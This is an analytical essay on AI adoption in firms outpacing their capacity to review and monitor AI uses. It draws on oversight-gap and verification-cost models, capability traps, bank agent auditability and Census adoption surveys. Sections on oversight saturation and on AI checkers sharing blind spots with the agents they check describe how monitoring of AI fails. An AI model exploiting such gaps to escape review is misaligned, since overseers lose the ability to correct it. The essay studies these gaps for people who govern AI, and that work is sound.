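# AI deployment pace, organizational absorption and unmanaged risk in firms

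## The question and the terms it uses

Firms that adopt artificial intelligence have to put the systems to use, check their work, keep a record of it and fix what goes wrong. Starting to use a system has become quick and cheap, but checking its work still takes people who know the business. If new uses arrive faster than a firm can check them, the unchecked ones pile up, and so do possible losses that nobody is watching for. This pressure is recent and growing. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau figures in which AI use among companies with 250 or more employees rose from 33 percent in January 2026 to 42 percent by August.

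This example is invented but ordinary. In January, the claims department of an insurer with 400 employees starts using a chatbot to summarize letters from customers. By March, the marketing team is drafting emails with the same chatbot, and someone in finance has set up an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting in other software) to match invoices to orders. A few underwriters paste medical reports into personal chatbot accounts. This is shadow AI, meaning AI that employees use for work without the firm's approval or knowledge. Two competent people in the risk team review new uses, but they are behind because more arrive each month than they can review. The backlog doesn't show up in the insurer's accounts or service figures.

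### Pace, monitoring and absorption

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) offers a workable unit for counting uses of AI, the "AI system-in-use", which includes the model or tool and the work practices, lines of authority, monitoring and correction around it. By this definition, the insurer's one chatbot counts as two uses, one in claims and one in marketing. An error in a claims summary can deprive a customer of a payout, while an error in a marketing email mostly causes embarrassment, and different people would have to notice each one.

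Deployment pace is the rate at which a firm puts new AI uses into live work or widens the powers of existing ones. Wider powers are easy to miss because they can be granted without buying new software. If in June the insurer lets its finance agent pay the invoices it has matched, that counts as a new deployment.

Monitoring capacity is the amount of AI activity a firm's staff and tools can log, check and correct in a given period. Having this capacity is different from using it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for AI companies that automate their own research, and it also applies to an insurer. The paper defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets, and notes that an organization with enough capacity may still forgo oversight because of cost or negligence. AI could narrow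 or widen this gap. It can free staff for checking, leave detailed logs and run some of the checks. But it also produces more work per hour to review, and people who no longer do a task by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors in it.

Capacity on paper can also exceed real capacity. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) compare the rate G at which AI agents generate decisions that need approval with the rate H at which a person can meaningfully verify them, that is, check whether an output or action was right. While G stays at or below H, reviewers can understand what they approve. Once G passes some multiple of H, they have too little time to understand each decision and rely on substitutes such as automated test results. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests makes this worse, because reading a test result always takes less effort than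 reading the work. The firm records the same approval either way. Their argument is deductive; they do not estimate the threshold, and they limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a count of sign-offs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar condition, "oversight saturation", and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets past review.

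Absorption is broader than monitoring and covers the changes in process, skills, data and management that a firm must make before a new technology works reliably in it. The insurer has to rewrite its claims procedure, clean up its customer records and teach handlers when to distrust a summary. These changes cost money well before they bring returns, which is one explanation for the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips after adoption and later rises above its starting level.

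A related, older concept in management research is absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined in *Absorptive Capacity* as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. It is the aptitude for absorption rather than the work itself. They argued that this aptitude depends largely on related knowledge the firm already has. They started from individual learning, with the example of students who learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew Pascal than if LISP was their first language. A firm can buy only some of this aptitude, because new hires and consultants lack the unwritten knowledge of how the firm runs. The aptitude also accumulates, so learning in one period makes learning in the next easier. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a firm that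 stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer recognize the signs that it should start again, and by then catching up costs more.

Cohen and Levinthal were explaining innovation and research spending, not accidents. Applied here, their argument implies that a firm cannot hire its way to competent checking in a month, but the risk of lockout is also a reason not to wait, since firms learn partly by doing. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) applies the concept to AI, arguing that once the same leading models are available to everyone, differences in results must come from differences in absorptive capacity. "Must" is too strong, because firms also differ in their customers, regulators and tasks. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) provides some supporting evidence. Among firms with similar exposure to generative AI, those with more technical skill and managerial capacity in 2022 were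 more likely to be hiring for generative AI skills in the year to September 2024, and earlier hiring for data science and machine learning made the largest difference. Hiring is only a proxy for adoption, and the result does not show which firms adopt AI well. If anything, it is a reason not to assume that capable firms have short backlogs, because they also deploy more.

### Unmanaged risk and accepted risk

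Unmanaged risk means possible losses from AI uses that no one in the firm has assessed, owns or monitors. A firm can also take a risk on purpose. The dictionary of SNIA, a data-storage trade association, defines *risk acceptance* as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", repeating the definition in ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management. Accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review.

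Suppose the insurer's claims director checks a sample of summaries, finds that one in 200 is bad, decides in writing that the firm can live with that rate and asks for a new sample every quarter. The firm has then accepted the risk. The decision may be poor, but somebody made it and somebody will notice if the rate climbs. The underwriters' personal accounts are unmanaged risk, even if the likely loss is smaller. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary US standards institute framework now under revision, likewise puts acceptance after the firm has identified the risk. It lists accepting a risk as one possible response, alongside mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. NIST also has firms document "residual" risk, the sum of what they have left unmitigated. A documented residual risk counts as managed in the sense used here.

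Unmanaged risk can build up without anyone installing new software. For example, a claims handler might change an insurer's claims policy by adding a line to a prompt so that claims under $500 skip the second review. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) uses the term "rule debt" for the burden that accumulates as decision rules move out of formal systems into prompts and agent workflows, because someone must eventually find them, test them and reconcile them with each other.

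### A backlog in numbers

If the insurer adds 20 uses a month and the risk team can review 12, eight go unreviewed each month, or 96 after a year. Suppose each unreviewed use has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any month, and reviewed uses are safe. The chance that none of the 96 has a serious failure in a given month is 0.99^96, or about 38 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 62 percent.

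The 1 percent rate is invented and probably too high, because at that rate the insurer would already have had about six serious failures while the backlog was building, and would have noticed them. At 0.1 percent, the figure for the twelfth month is 9 percent. Seeing what changes the result is more useful than the figure itself.

The chance of a failure depends heavily on which uses the team reviews. Suppose 4 of the 20 uses that arrive each month are dangerous, with a 4 percent monthly chance of failure each, and the other 16 are low-risk, at 0.25 percent each, so the average is still 1 percent. If the team picks its 12 at random, the chance of a failure stays at about 62 percent. If it reviews the 4 dangerous ones first, the backlog is still 96 but contains only low-risk uses, and the chance drops to about 21 percent. If it clears easy cases to keep its numbers up and leaves the dangerous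 ones, the chance rises to about seven in eight. Dangerous uses probably take longer to review, too. If each takes three times the effort, reviewing the four takes the whole month and the backlog doubles to 192 low-risk uses, but the insurer's chance of a failure is 38 percent, still well below the 62 percent under random review.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) states the general principle of directing scarce review to where it improves quality most. This differs slightly from reviewing the riskiest uses first, because review is wasted on a danger it cannot reduce. Both rules require someone to sort the uses before reviewing them, so neither covers shadow AI, which is never submitted for review.

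If all 96 uses run on one vendor's model and fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure in the month is 1 percent instead of 62. The expected number of failures is still about one a month, but they come 96 at a time. With the backlog held at 96, the insurer would have an 89 percent chance of getting through a whole year without a failure. Its managers could easily conclude that the backlog was harmless, although a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of correlated failures.

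Better models that halve the failure rate to 0.5 percent lower the chance of at least one failure from 62 percent to 38 percent. If nothing else changes, the backlog reaches 192 after another year and the chance returns to 62 percent. The insurer could also lose the gain sooner if it trusted the better models more and added 28 uses a month instead of 20, because the backlog would then reach 192 in the first year. The backlog grows by the difference between the uses added and the uses reviewed, so a modest change in either makes a large change in the backlog. Raising reviews from 12 to 16 a month, for example, lowers the chance of a failure as much as halving the failure rate does.

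Assuming a steady 12 reviews a month is generous, because reviews go stale as models, prompts and permissions change. If each use needs a fresh review after a year, repeat reviews fill all 12 monthly slots in the second year. None of that year's 240 new uses gets a review, and the backlog reaches 336 by the end of the year.

The backlog may also reduce capacity. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) simulated an organization facing a stream of routine interruptions, drawing on cases such as the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife. In their model, unresolved interruptions raise stress, which speeds people up at first but impairs their performance past a certain point. When they doubled the arrival rate for one minute, the simulated organization recovered. When they raised it by 120 percent for one minute, the organization collapsed even though arrivals had returned to normal.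 The model is about emergencies that people must resolve within minutes or hours, so the numbers do not transfer to a risk team. It also assumes that nobody can safely ignore a pending interruption, whereas an unreviewed chatbot keeps producing summaries without interrupting anyone. An AI backlog may therefore put no strain on reviewers at all, which would make it easier to tolerate and slower to be noticed.

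### When adoption outpaces monitoring

Adoption is outpacing monitoring when a falling share of a firm's live AI uses have an owner, a log and a way to be stopped. Each part of this definition has a counterpart in NIST's list of outcomes, which includes an inventory of AI systems, clear roles, monitoring in production, and a way to switch off a system that does not work as intended, with someone assigned to do it. NIST does not combine these into a single measure.

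Suppose the insurer began the year with 60 older uses, all of them covered in this sense, and that every review leaves a use covered. The covered share falls from 100 percent to 68 over the year. It then drifts towards 60 percent, which is 12 out of 20, and almost stops moving, while the number of uncovered uses still grows by eight a month. That number therefore belongs next to the share, which shows whether monitoring is losing ground but not how much is exposed.

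Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a use that passes may have an owner in name only or a log that nobody reads. Being able to stop an agent may also not help much. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that kill-switches and rollbacks might not work for agents whose actions are irreversible. Switching off the finance agent does not bring back a payment, so the stop has to come before the money leaves. Shadow AI also inflates the share, because the total leaves out uses that the firm does not know about. Finally, governing a use is not the same as making it safe. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* applied NIST's framework to test cases in consumer lending and found that reducing risk was harder than producing governance value.

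Outsiders cannot calculate the share, so evidence on it has to be indirect. Saeri and colleagues note that neither regulators nor researchers can inspect how a company manages the risks of its AI systems. They instead coded what 200 of the world's largest companies acknowledge in public, and they estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledge no AI risk. This estimate measures disclosure, and a company may manage a risk without disclosing it or disclose one and do nothing about it.

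The first question, about capacity, is whether a firm's checking can grow as fast as its use of AI. The relevant evidence includes adoption statistics, plant-level productivity data, trials of how well people catch AI errors, and the histories of firms that automated too early. The second question, about incentives, is whether a firm that could check would choose to pay for it. It might not, because part of the loss may fall on customers or other outsiders (an externality), and rivals may be getting ahead by cutting safety. The evidence on this comes from economic models of competition and records of what firms under financial pressure have done about safety. Counting uncovered uses cannot separate the two problems, because a firm that is unable to check and a firm that would rather not can have identical backlogs. More reviewers or better tools would help the unable firm, but the unwilling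 one would need a reason to use them.

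## Economic models of unchecked work piling up

The insurer's backlog grew because 20 new uses of AI arrived each month and its risk team could review only 12. Several models offer possible explanations for such numbers. Some focus on the cost of checking and firms' reluctance to pay it, others on teams that fall behind and then lose the capacity they had. These models are more arguments than measurements, so it matters what evidence would count against each one.

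### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is a measure of the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it halves whenever computing power doubles. The cost to verify is an expert's wage times the feedback delay, divided by the expert's experience. Feedback delay is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost to verify because a veteran can often tell how something will turn out without waiting.

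A firm gives a task to an agent if that costs less than paying a person. It checks the result if the check costs less than the verification budget, the most the firm will pay to make that task safe. These two tests sort tasks into four zones. The figures below are invented and are for an expert who earns $100 an hour, has an experience score of 10 and works 2,000 hours a year. The paper uses one wage and one budget for the whole economy, but here each task has its own.

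| Task | Agent's cost | Person's cost | Feedback delay | Cost to check | Budget for checking | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an invoice to an order | $0.10 | $4 | 3 minutes | $0.50 | $2 | Safe industrial |
| Pricing a liability policy | $5 | $600 | 3 years | $60,000 | $500 | Runaway risk |
| Mending a burst pipe | $20,000 | $300 | 6 minutes | $1 | $50 | Human artisan |
| Choosing a chief executive | $5 million | $200,000 | 5 years | $100,000 | $50,000 | Pure tacit |

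The dangerous zone is runaway risk, where work is cheap to automate and too expensive to check. The $60,000 cost of checking one liability policy seems far too high, since nobody spends three years inspecting it. Catalini and colleagues defend the formula by saying that the firm pays the expert to answer for the outcome, however few minutes the inspection takes. But an expert can answer for many policies at once. Spread over 1,000 open policies, the cost is $60 each, which moves pricing into the safe zone. This works only if the policies don't all go wrong together, which they might if a single AI model priced them. The size of the risk zone therefore depends a lot on how correlated the errors are, which the cost formula leaves out.

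The paper's main measure is the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In the table both shares are two out of four, so the gap is zero even though the liability policy is in the risk zone. The burst pipe offsets it, because people can afford to check that task but agents can't do it cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the share of tasks in the risk zone drives the danger. The gap equals that share only when there are no tasks like the burst pipe, so anyone testing the model should count the tasks in the risk zone directly.

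### Why leaving work unchecked can pay

Suppose an agent saves the insurer $100,000 a year on claims. Unchecked, it makes errors that cost $150,000 a year. The insurer pays $30,000 of that, and its customers bear the rest. Suppose also that checking would cost $60,000 a year and prevent every error. The insurer gains $70,000 from the unchecked agent but would gain only $40,000 from a checked one, so it doesn't check. With customers' losses included, the unchecked agent causes a net loss of $50,000, while a checked one would produce a net gain of $40,000. The insurer would start checking if it had to bear more than 40 percent of the losses, because its share would then exceed the $60,000 cost of checking.

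In the paper's version, the firm picks the checking budget that minimizes the cost of checks plus its expected liability for unchecked work. The best budget rises with liability and the number of agents, and falls as agents become more reliable. The effect of agent numbers runs counter to the paper's more pessimistic passages, since a firm with 10,000 agents has more reason to check than a firm with ten. However, firms benefit from the tools and lessons from each other's checking, so each would prefer that others pay for it.

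The model would probably be wrong if, on tasks of similar difficulty, firms that bear little of the loss from AI errors checked as much as firms that bear most of it.

The paper's formula for the harmful work that gets through multiplies the amount of agent work by the share nobody verifies and by the degree to which agents depart from what people intended. With 1,000 units of agent work, 600 of them verified, and a 5 percent departure, 20 harmful units get through. If the firm doubles the agent work but still verifies only 600 units, all of the extra work goes unchecked and the harmful units more than triple, to 70.

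These are only the harmful units. Catalini and colleagues go further and assume that unverified agent work adds nothing to useful output, even when it is correct. That is too harsh, because a correct summary of a customer's letter helps the claims handler whether or not anyone has verified it. The assumption makes growth in unchecked work look worse than it would be in a firm whose agents are usually right.

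### Where the checkers come from

People learn to check work by first doing that work themselves. In the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "missing junior loop". A firm that automates entry-level work saves money now but later has fewer people competent to check work. Because trained people can move to other employers, part of the cost of not training them falls on other firms.

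Suppose learning time adds 0.6 units of experience a year and 10 percent of experience fades each year, so that experience settles at 6 units. If agents take over half the routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually settles at 3 units and the cost of checking doubles. After five years, experience is about 4.8 units and checking costs 24 percent more. After ten years, the figures are about 4.1 units and 46 percent. The loop is too slow to explain a backlog that appeared within months, but it could make one much harder to clear in the 2030s.

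As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This finding supports the first step in their argument, the loss of junior jobs, but it is too early to support the last, a shortage of people able to check work. Simulated practice, which Catalini and colleagues recommend, might also replace some of the lost experience.

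The loop also has a weakness within the model because it holds experts' wages fixed. A later section of the paper assumes that pay rises faster than experience, so the most experienced checkers cost the most per task. Under that assumption, a loss of experience would make checking cheaper, the opposite of what the loop predicts. Scarcity could still raise the remaining experts' pay, but the paper doesn't solve for wages, so the direction of the effect is less certain than the prose suggests.

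### When deadlines crowd out maintenance

In the AI model, the firm understands its own interests and leaves other people with the losses. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes firms that hurt themselves, based on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, cars and telecommunications. In its model, output is time spent working multiplied by capability, which is roughly what an hour of work yields. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and removing the causes of defects.

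A manager who needs more output this week can ask for longer hours. When staff have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance. Output rises right away, but capability declines later. The resulting shortfall brings more pressure, and staff cut maintenance again. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap". To escape it, a firm has to accept lower output for a while.

Managers also tend to draw the wrong conclusion when pressure raises output. In one of the paper's examples, pressure from above yields six extra hours of production per worker per week. Two come from shorter breaks and less idling, and four come from skipped training and improvement work. The manager sees all six, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. Staff make this worse by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress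 meeting the "liars' club". Repenning and Sterman also stress how managers explain poor performance and how long improvement takes to produce results in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, a study of one firm's attempt to improve two core processes.

The best evidence that a firm can escape such a backlog comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it was spending 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry leaders, yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 percent lower. At plants that adopted a program of planned maintenance, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent, while at 23 comparable plants that didn't, costs rose by 7 percent. Plants weren't assigned to the program at random, so more motivated managers may explain some of the difference. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio,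 maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months of a similar program, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58.

For an AI user, maintenance would include reading samples of output, keeping usable logs and documenting prompts. The trap model predicts that a firm that cuts this work will gain at first and later fall behind a similar firm that kept it. If the gains lasted for years with no rise in errors or rework, the model would be wrong about AI. A test would have to allow for the release of better AI systems every few months, since they could hide the decay. The model also implies that liability alone won't always fix the problem, since Du Pont fell into the trap even though it was already paying for its own breakdowns.

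### When the queue slows the people clearing it

Rudolph and Repenning simulated an organization that survived when interruptions doubled for one minute but collapsed after a slightly larger surge. They explain the difference with a tipping point. The pace people need is the number of interruptions waiting divided by the time in which they want to clear them. Stress is that pace relative to their normal one.

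Performance rises with stress and then falls, so people exactly keep up with a given rate of incoming work at two levels of stress. Near the lower level, disturbances die out. The higher level is the tipping point, beyond which a longer queue slows people down and so lengthens the queue further. As the normal workload rises, the two levels move closer together until they meet at full capacity, where the smallest disturbance can start a collapse. A team that runs close to capacity may therefore look efficient but have almost no margin for disturbances.

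The variability of arrivals matters as well as their average. In one pair of simulations, doubling the variability while keeping the average the same turned a system that coped into one that collapsed after about an hour. Even at the lowest variability tested, the time to collapse ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes, so a long period without collapse did not mean the system was safe.

The closest match in AI is an agent that stops and waits for a person's approval. If the insurer's finance agent needs sign-off on each payment, a long queue delays payments to suppliers, and someone will complain. The model assumes that people notice their errors at once, so interruptions they handle badly stay in the queue. But a payment approved in a hurry leaves the queue and looks finished, even if it contains an error. Overload in AI review may therefore show up as a jump in missed errors while the queue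 stays short.

Data could contradict that jump by showing that missed errors rise in steady proportion to workload, with no sign of a tipping point. Rudolph and Repenning acknowledge that the hump-shaped link between stress and performance is contested, but they argue that it is best supported for tasks under severe time pressure, such as the emergencies they model.

### How much authority a firm can defend

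A check can also come months after the decision, when an examiner asks a bank why its agent refused a loan. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) defines a "verifiability gap" as the verification that an agent's authority requires minus the verification that the bank's retained evidence can support, with a minimum of zero. The evidence may explain why the agent acted, or let someone reproduce the decision. An agent that only summarizes loan files needs much less evidence than one that can refuse applicants, even if both run on the same model.

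Han argues that this retained capacity limits how much authority a firm can defensibly give an agent. As agents improve, the authority firms grant them should level off below what the agents could technically do, and sooner where the stakes are higher. A bank can raise this limit by keeping better records, but doing so takes more storage and reduces speed and flexibility.

Han ran 32 constructed financial cases through four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The second release reached the same usual decision as the first in every case. The third changed three decisions, all toward more caution, such as from "buy" to "hold". In another test, a single agent and a ten-agent arrangement of the same model agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A vendor's update could therefore leave a bank unable to replay an earlier decision, even if the bank had changed nothing itself. A bank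 could also change its lending policy unintentionally by rearranging its agents.

None of this shows firms limiting their agents' powers. Replay may also be too strict a standard, since a bank can't rerun a human loan officer either and has long relied on that officer's records and stated reasons. Han answers that an AI system's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached the decision, though the same is sometimes true of people. A narrower prediction is easier to test, namely that failures to replay old decisions should cluster around system updates instead of rising smoothly with the decisions' age.

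### Does checking depend on human time?

Catalini and colleagues treat human time as the limit on checking, partly by definition. They count a check as execution rather than verification once someone has turned it into something a machine can measure, such as a software test, so the checks that remain all need people. It is unclear how large that remainder is and whether it is shrinking.

The difficulty of checking work varies greatly between tasks. The paper's easy cases are mathematical proofs and protein structures, where people can confirm an answer without knowing how the AI found it. Its hard cases include thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Much office work falls in between, and better logs can make some of it easier to check by helping people find errors sooner.

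Sampling also weakens the link between output and human hours. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen claims summaries and finds no serious errors, the firm can be about 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1 percent. That holds for 30,000 summaries or 3 million, provided the reviewer recognizes errors and the system doesn't change. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 summaries with no serious errors, so sampling is poorly suited to preventing rare disasters. It also leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected. The paper predicts that firms will resort to sampling and treats this as rationing, but for common, low-stakes errors it may be all the checking a firm needs.

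In the model, human time is the bottleneck. That would be wrong if the hours people spend checking every thousand agent actions fell for years without a rise in errors discovered late.

### Can AI check AI?

The model lets firms use AI to check agents' work, at a cost that falls toward zero as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues argue that when the checker and the agent have similar designs and training, they share blind spots, so the checker approves the same plausible mistakes that the agent makes. The model therefore adds a penalty that makes agents drift away from human intent many times faster under AI checking than under human checking. The paper assumes this multiplier and does not measure it.

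Shared blind spots make a checker less useful, but they don't by themselves make it worse than no checker. Suppose an agent gets 2 percent of its work wrong. Human reviewers have time to read a random tenth of the output and catch 90 percent of the errors in it, so errors remain in 1.82 percent of the work. An AI checker that misses 60 percent of the errors leaves only 1.2 percent, because it reads everything. Using both leaves about 1.1 percent, if the reviewers catch the AI checker's misses as easily as other errors.

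The harm comes from how the firm responds to the AI checker. The firm might use it to replace reviewers who could have read all of the output, which would raise the remaining errors from 0.2 percent to 1.2 percent. Or it might trust the approvals and deploy more. In the example where reviewers read only a tenth of the output, expanding the work by a little over half would let through as many errors as before the firm added the checker. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument that automated tests make approvals less meaningful also depends on this change in human behavior.

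The size of the penalty depends on how often the agent and its checker are wrong about the same things. A researcher could test this by giving the same set of known errors to checkers from the agent's developer and from other developers, then comparing which errors they miss. If a different developer's model missed mostly the same ones, adding it as a checker would help little. If the misses barely overlapped, the paper's assumption would be far too pessimistic for firms that mix vendors. Only trials can establish how much human or machine review catches in practice.

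Independent checkers may be hard to find in concentrated markets. Han examined 24 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 in the six largest reporting states and found that two automated systems handled 78 to 90 percent of automated credit decisions each year. Consistent verdicts can also mislead. When Han chained 40 agents running on a small open model, they escalated all eight money-laundering cases, whereas a single agent had cleared some and escalated others. The 40-agent chain's verdicts were more repeatable than a five-agent chain's, partly because it had stopped distinguishing between cases. A firm that judged its checker by consistency could have mistaken this for an improvement.

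### Do firms stop deploying what they cannot check?

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the pressure to automate to push firms into unchecked deployment, whereas Han expects authority to level off. The insurer could do either, depending on how much it bears of the losses its claims agent causes. If checking the agent costs $120,000 a year and the agent saves only $100,000, a checked agent is not worth having. The insurer still profits from running the agent unchecked if it bears less than two-thirds of the $150,000 in losses, but if it bears more, it does better to leave the work to people. Heavily regulated banks may therefore behave as Han predicts, while firms whose mistakes harm outsiders may behave as Catalini and colleagues predict.

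The case for the runaway zone includes some evidence of restraint. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely adopted uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They take this as a sign that verification limits the value of AI, but it also suggests that users sort tasks by how easy they are to check. Catalini and colleagues also cite a model by Athey and colleagues (2020) in which a firm may do best to keep decisions with people even when the AI predicts better, because workers stop gathering useful information once the AI usually decides.

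Records of the permissions that firms give their agents for tasks with slow feedback could distinguish between these accounts. If firms widened permissions only where they had also increased checking, even when they bore little of the loss from errors, Catalini and colleagues would be wrong about unchecked deployment. If firms that bear most of the loss from their own errors widened permissions without more checking, neither Han's ceiling nor the account in which firms weigh their liability correctly would hold. The capability trap would fit that result better, because it describes managers who mistake skipped maintenance for higher productivity.

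## How fast firms are adopting AI

In the models above, unchecked work piles up because firms keep adding new uses of AI. How quickly they add them depends partly on how technologies spread, and economists have long records of that from farms and factories.

### Hybrid corn and electric motors

Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, tracked the share of corn acreage that farmers in each US state planted with hybrid seed. In state after state the share rose slowly, then steeply, then leveled off. Griliches fitted the records with an S-shaped logistic curve:

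share = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here K is the ceiling, b sets the steepness, a sets the starting date and t is time in years. Iowa's farmers took about four years to increase hybrids from 10 to 90 percent of their acreage. Farmers in the South started later and switched more slowly. Griliches attributed most of the difference to profit. Seed companies went to the best markets first, and farmers switched faster where hybrids added more to the value of an acre.

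If the ceiling on adoption is 100 percent, the odds of use (users divided by non-users) multiply by the same factor every year. In Iowa the odds rose 81-fold in four years, from 1:9 to 9:1, so they tripled each year.

Electric motors took far longer to spread. Paul David reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that they supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took roughly two more decades to reach half, which means the odds grew by about 16 percent a year. The motors worked, but the factories were built around steam engines that turned long overhead shafts, and many owners just put one big electric motor where the engine had been. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the flow of work, which often required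 a new building. Firms with sound old factories had little reason to hurry, so slow absorption delayed adoption.

Griliches measured adoption in acres and David measured it in horsepower, so both captured how much of the work the new technology did. Most AI surveys instead count the firms that use AI. A farmer who tried hybrid seed on a single acre added very little to the Iowa figure, but a firm that tries one chatbot counts as much as a firm that has reorganized around AI.

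### The Census count

The main US data on AI adoption by firms come from a Census Bureau survey sent to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, when the survey first included a question about AI, 3.7 percent of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

In November 2025, the Bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The reported rate jumped to 17 percent, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording. Reported use rose by 159 percent among manufacturers and by 47 percent among professional services firms when the question changed. Manufacturers had presumably been using AI more in the office than on the factory floor.

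Alongside the new question, the Bureau ran a longer supplement, which about 117,000 businesses answered. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses these responses to estimate that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises this to 32 percent, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. Among firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed.

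The rate has since risen, to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, and 25.0 percent in the two weeks to November 1, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's reproduction of the Census series. The wording changed again between those two readings. Following an executive order, the form now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this means what people used to call AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The first reading under the new name was 24.2 percent, so the renaming does not seem to have confused many respondents, though noise in the data could mask a small effect.

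Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits two straight lines to the data from before the November 2025 break and finds that adoption growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg calls the result exploratory because the August 2024 date was estimated from the data rather than set in advance. The change in slope may also just reflect the early part of an S-curve, which bends upward, so two straight lines would fit it with different slopes even if adoption had followed the same curve throughout.

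### Why the surveys disagree

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026, the same months as the Census supplement. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, with rates of 78 percent in the United States, 71 percent in the United Kingdom, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia. The US rate is more than four times the Census figure. Other measures fall between the two. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that more than half of the firms had invested in AI, a measure that can miss firms using only free chatbots.

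A Federal Reserve note, Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), compares the American surveys. The table gives their adoption rates for the end of 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, each firm counted once | Someone at the firm | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% | Firms |
| Census, weighted by employees | Someone at the firm | The same | 32% | Workforce at firms that use AI |
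| Survey of Business Uncertainty (the US part of *Firm Data on AI*) | Executives | Any item on a list of AI technologies | 78% | Workforce at firms that use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI at work | 41% | Workers |

Allen thinks the biggest reason the adoption rates differ is that the surveys sample different firms and what each rate is a percentage of varies. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workforce. They make up 2 percent of responses to the Census survey and 27 percent of responses to the executive survey. These differences explain some of the gap, but less than Allen suggests. Weighting the Census figure by employees raises it from 18 to 32 percent, which closes only 14 points of a 60-point gap. The heaviest users in the Census data are very large firms in information, professional services and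 finance. Their employment-weighted rate is 60 to 70 percent, which is still below the executive survey's average for the whole economy.

Question wording probably explains much of the remaining difference. The Census asks one yes-or-no question about a two-week window. The executives see a list that includes text generation, image processing, machine learning for data, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and they tick whatever their firm uses. A list reminds respondents of uses they might forget, and it also includes older technology that they might not think of as AI. European data show how much the wording matters. The main EU survey asks about specific technologies for any purpose, and across European countries it finds about five times as many firms using AI for some purpose as for production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that relationship to the US rate of 7 percent in early 2025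 and got 34 percent for any purpose, twice what the reworded Census question found.

The surveys also differ in who answers them. Around one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Senior executives are better placed to know, but Allen points out that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a step toward efficiency. Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10 percent of the businesses that received the supplement replied. If the businesses that didn't reply use AI more or less than those that did, the Census figure is off by an unknown amount.

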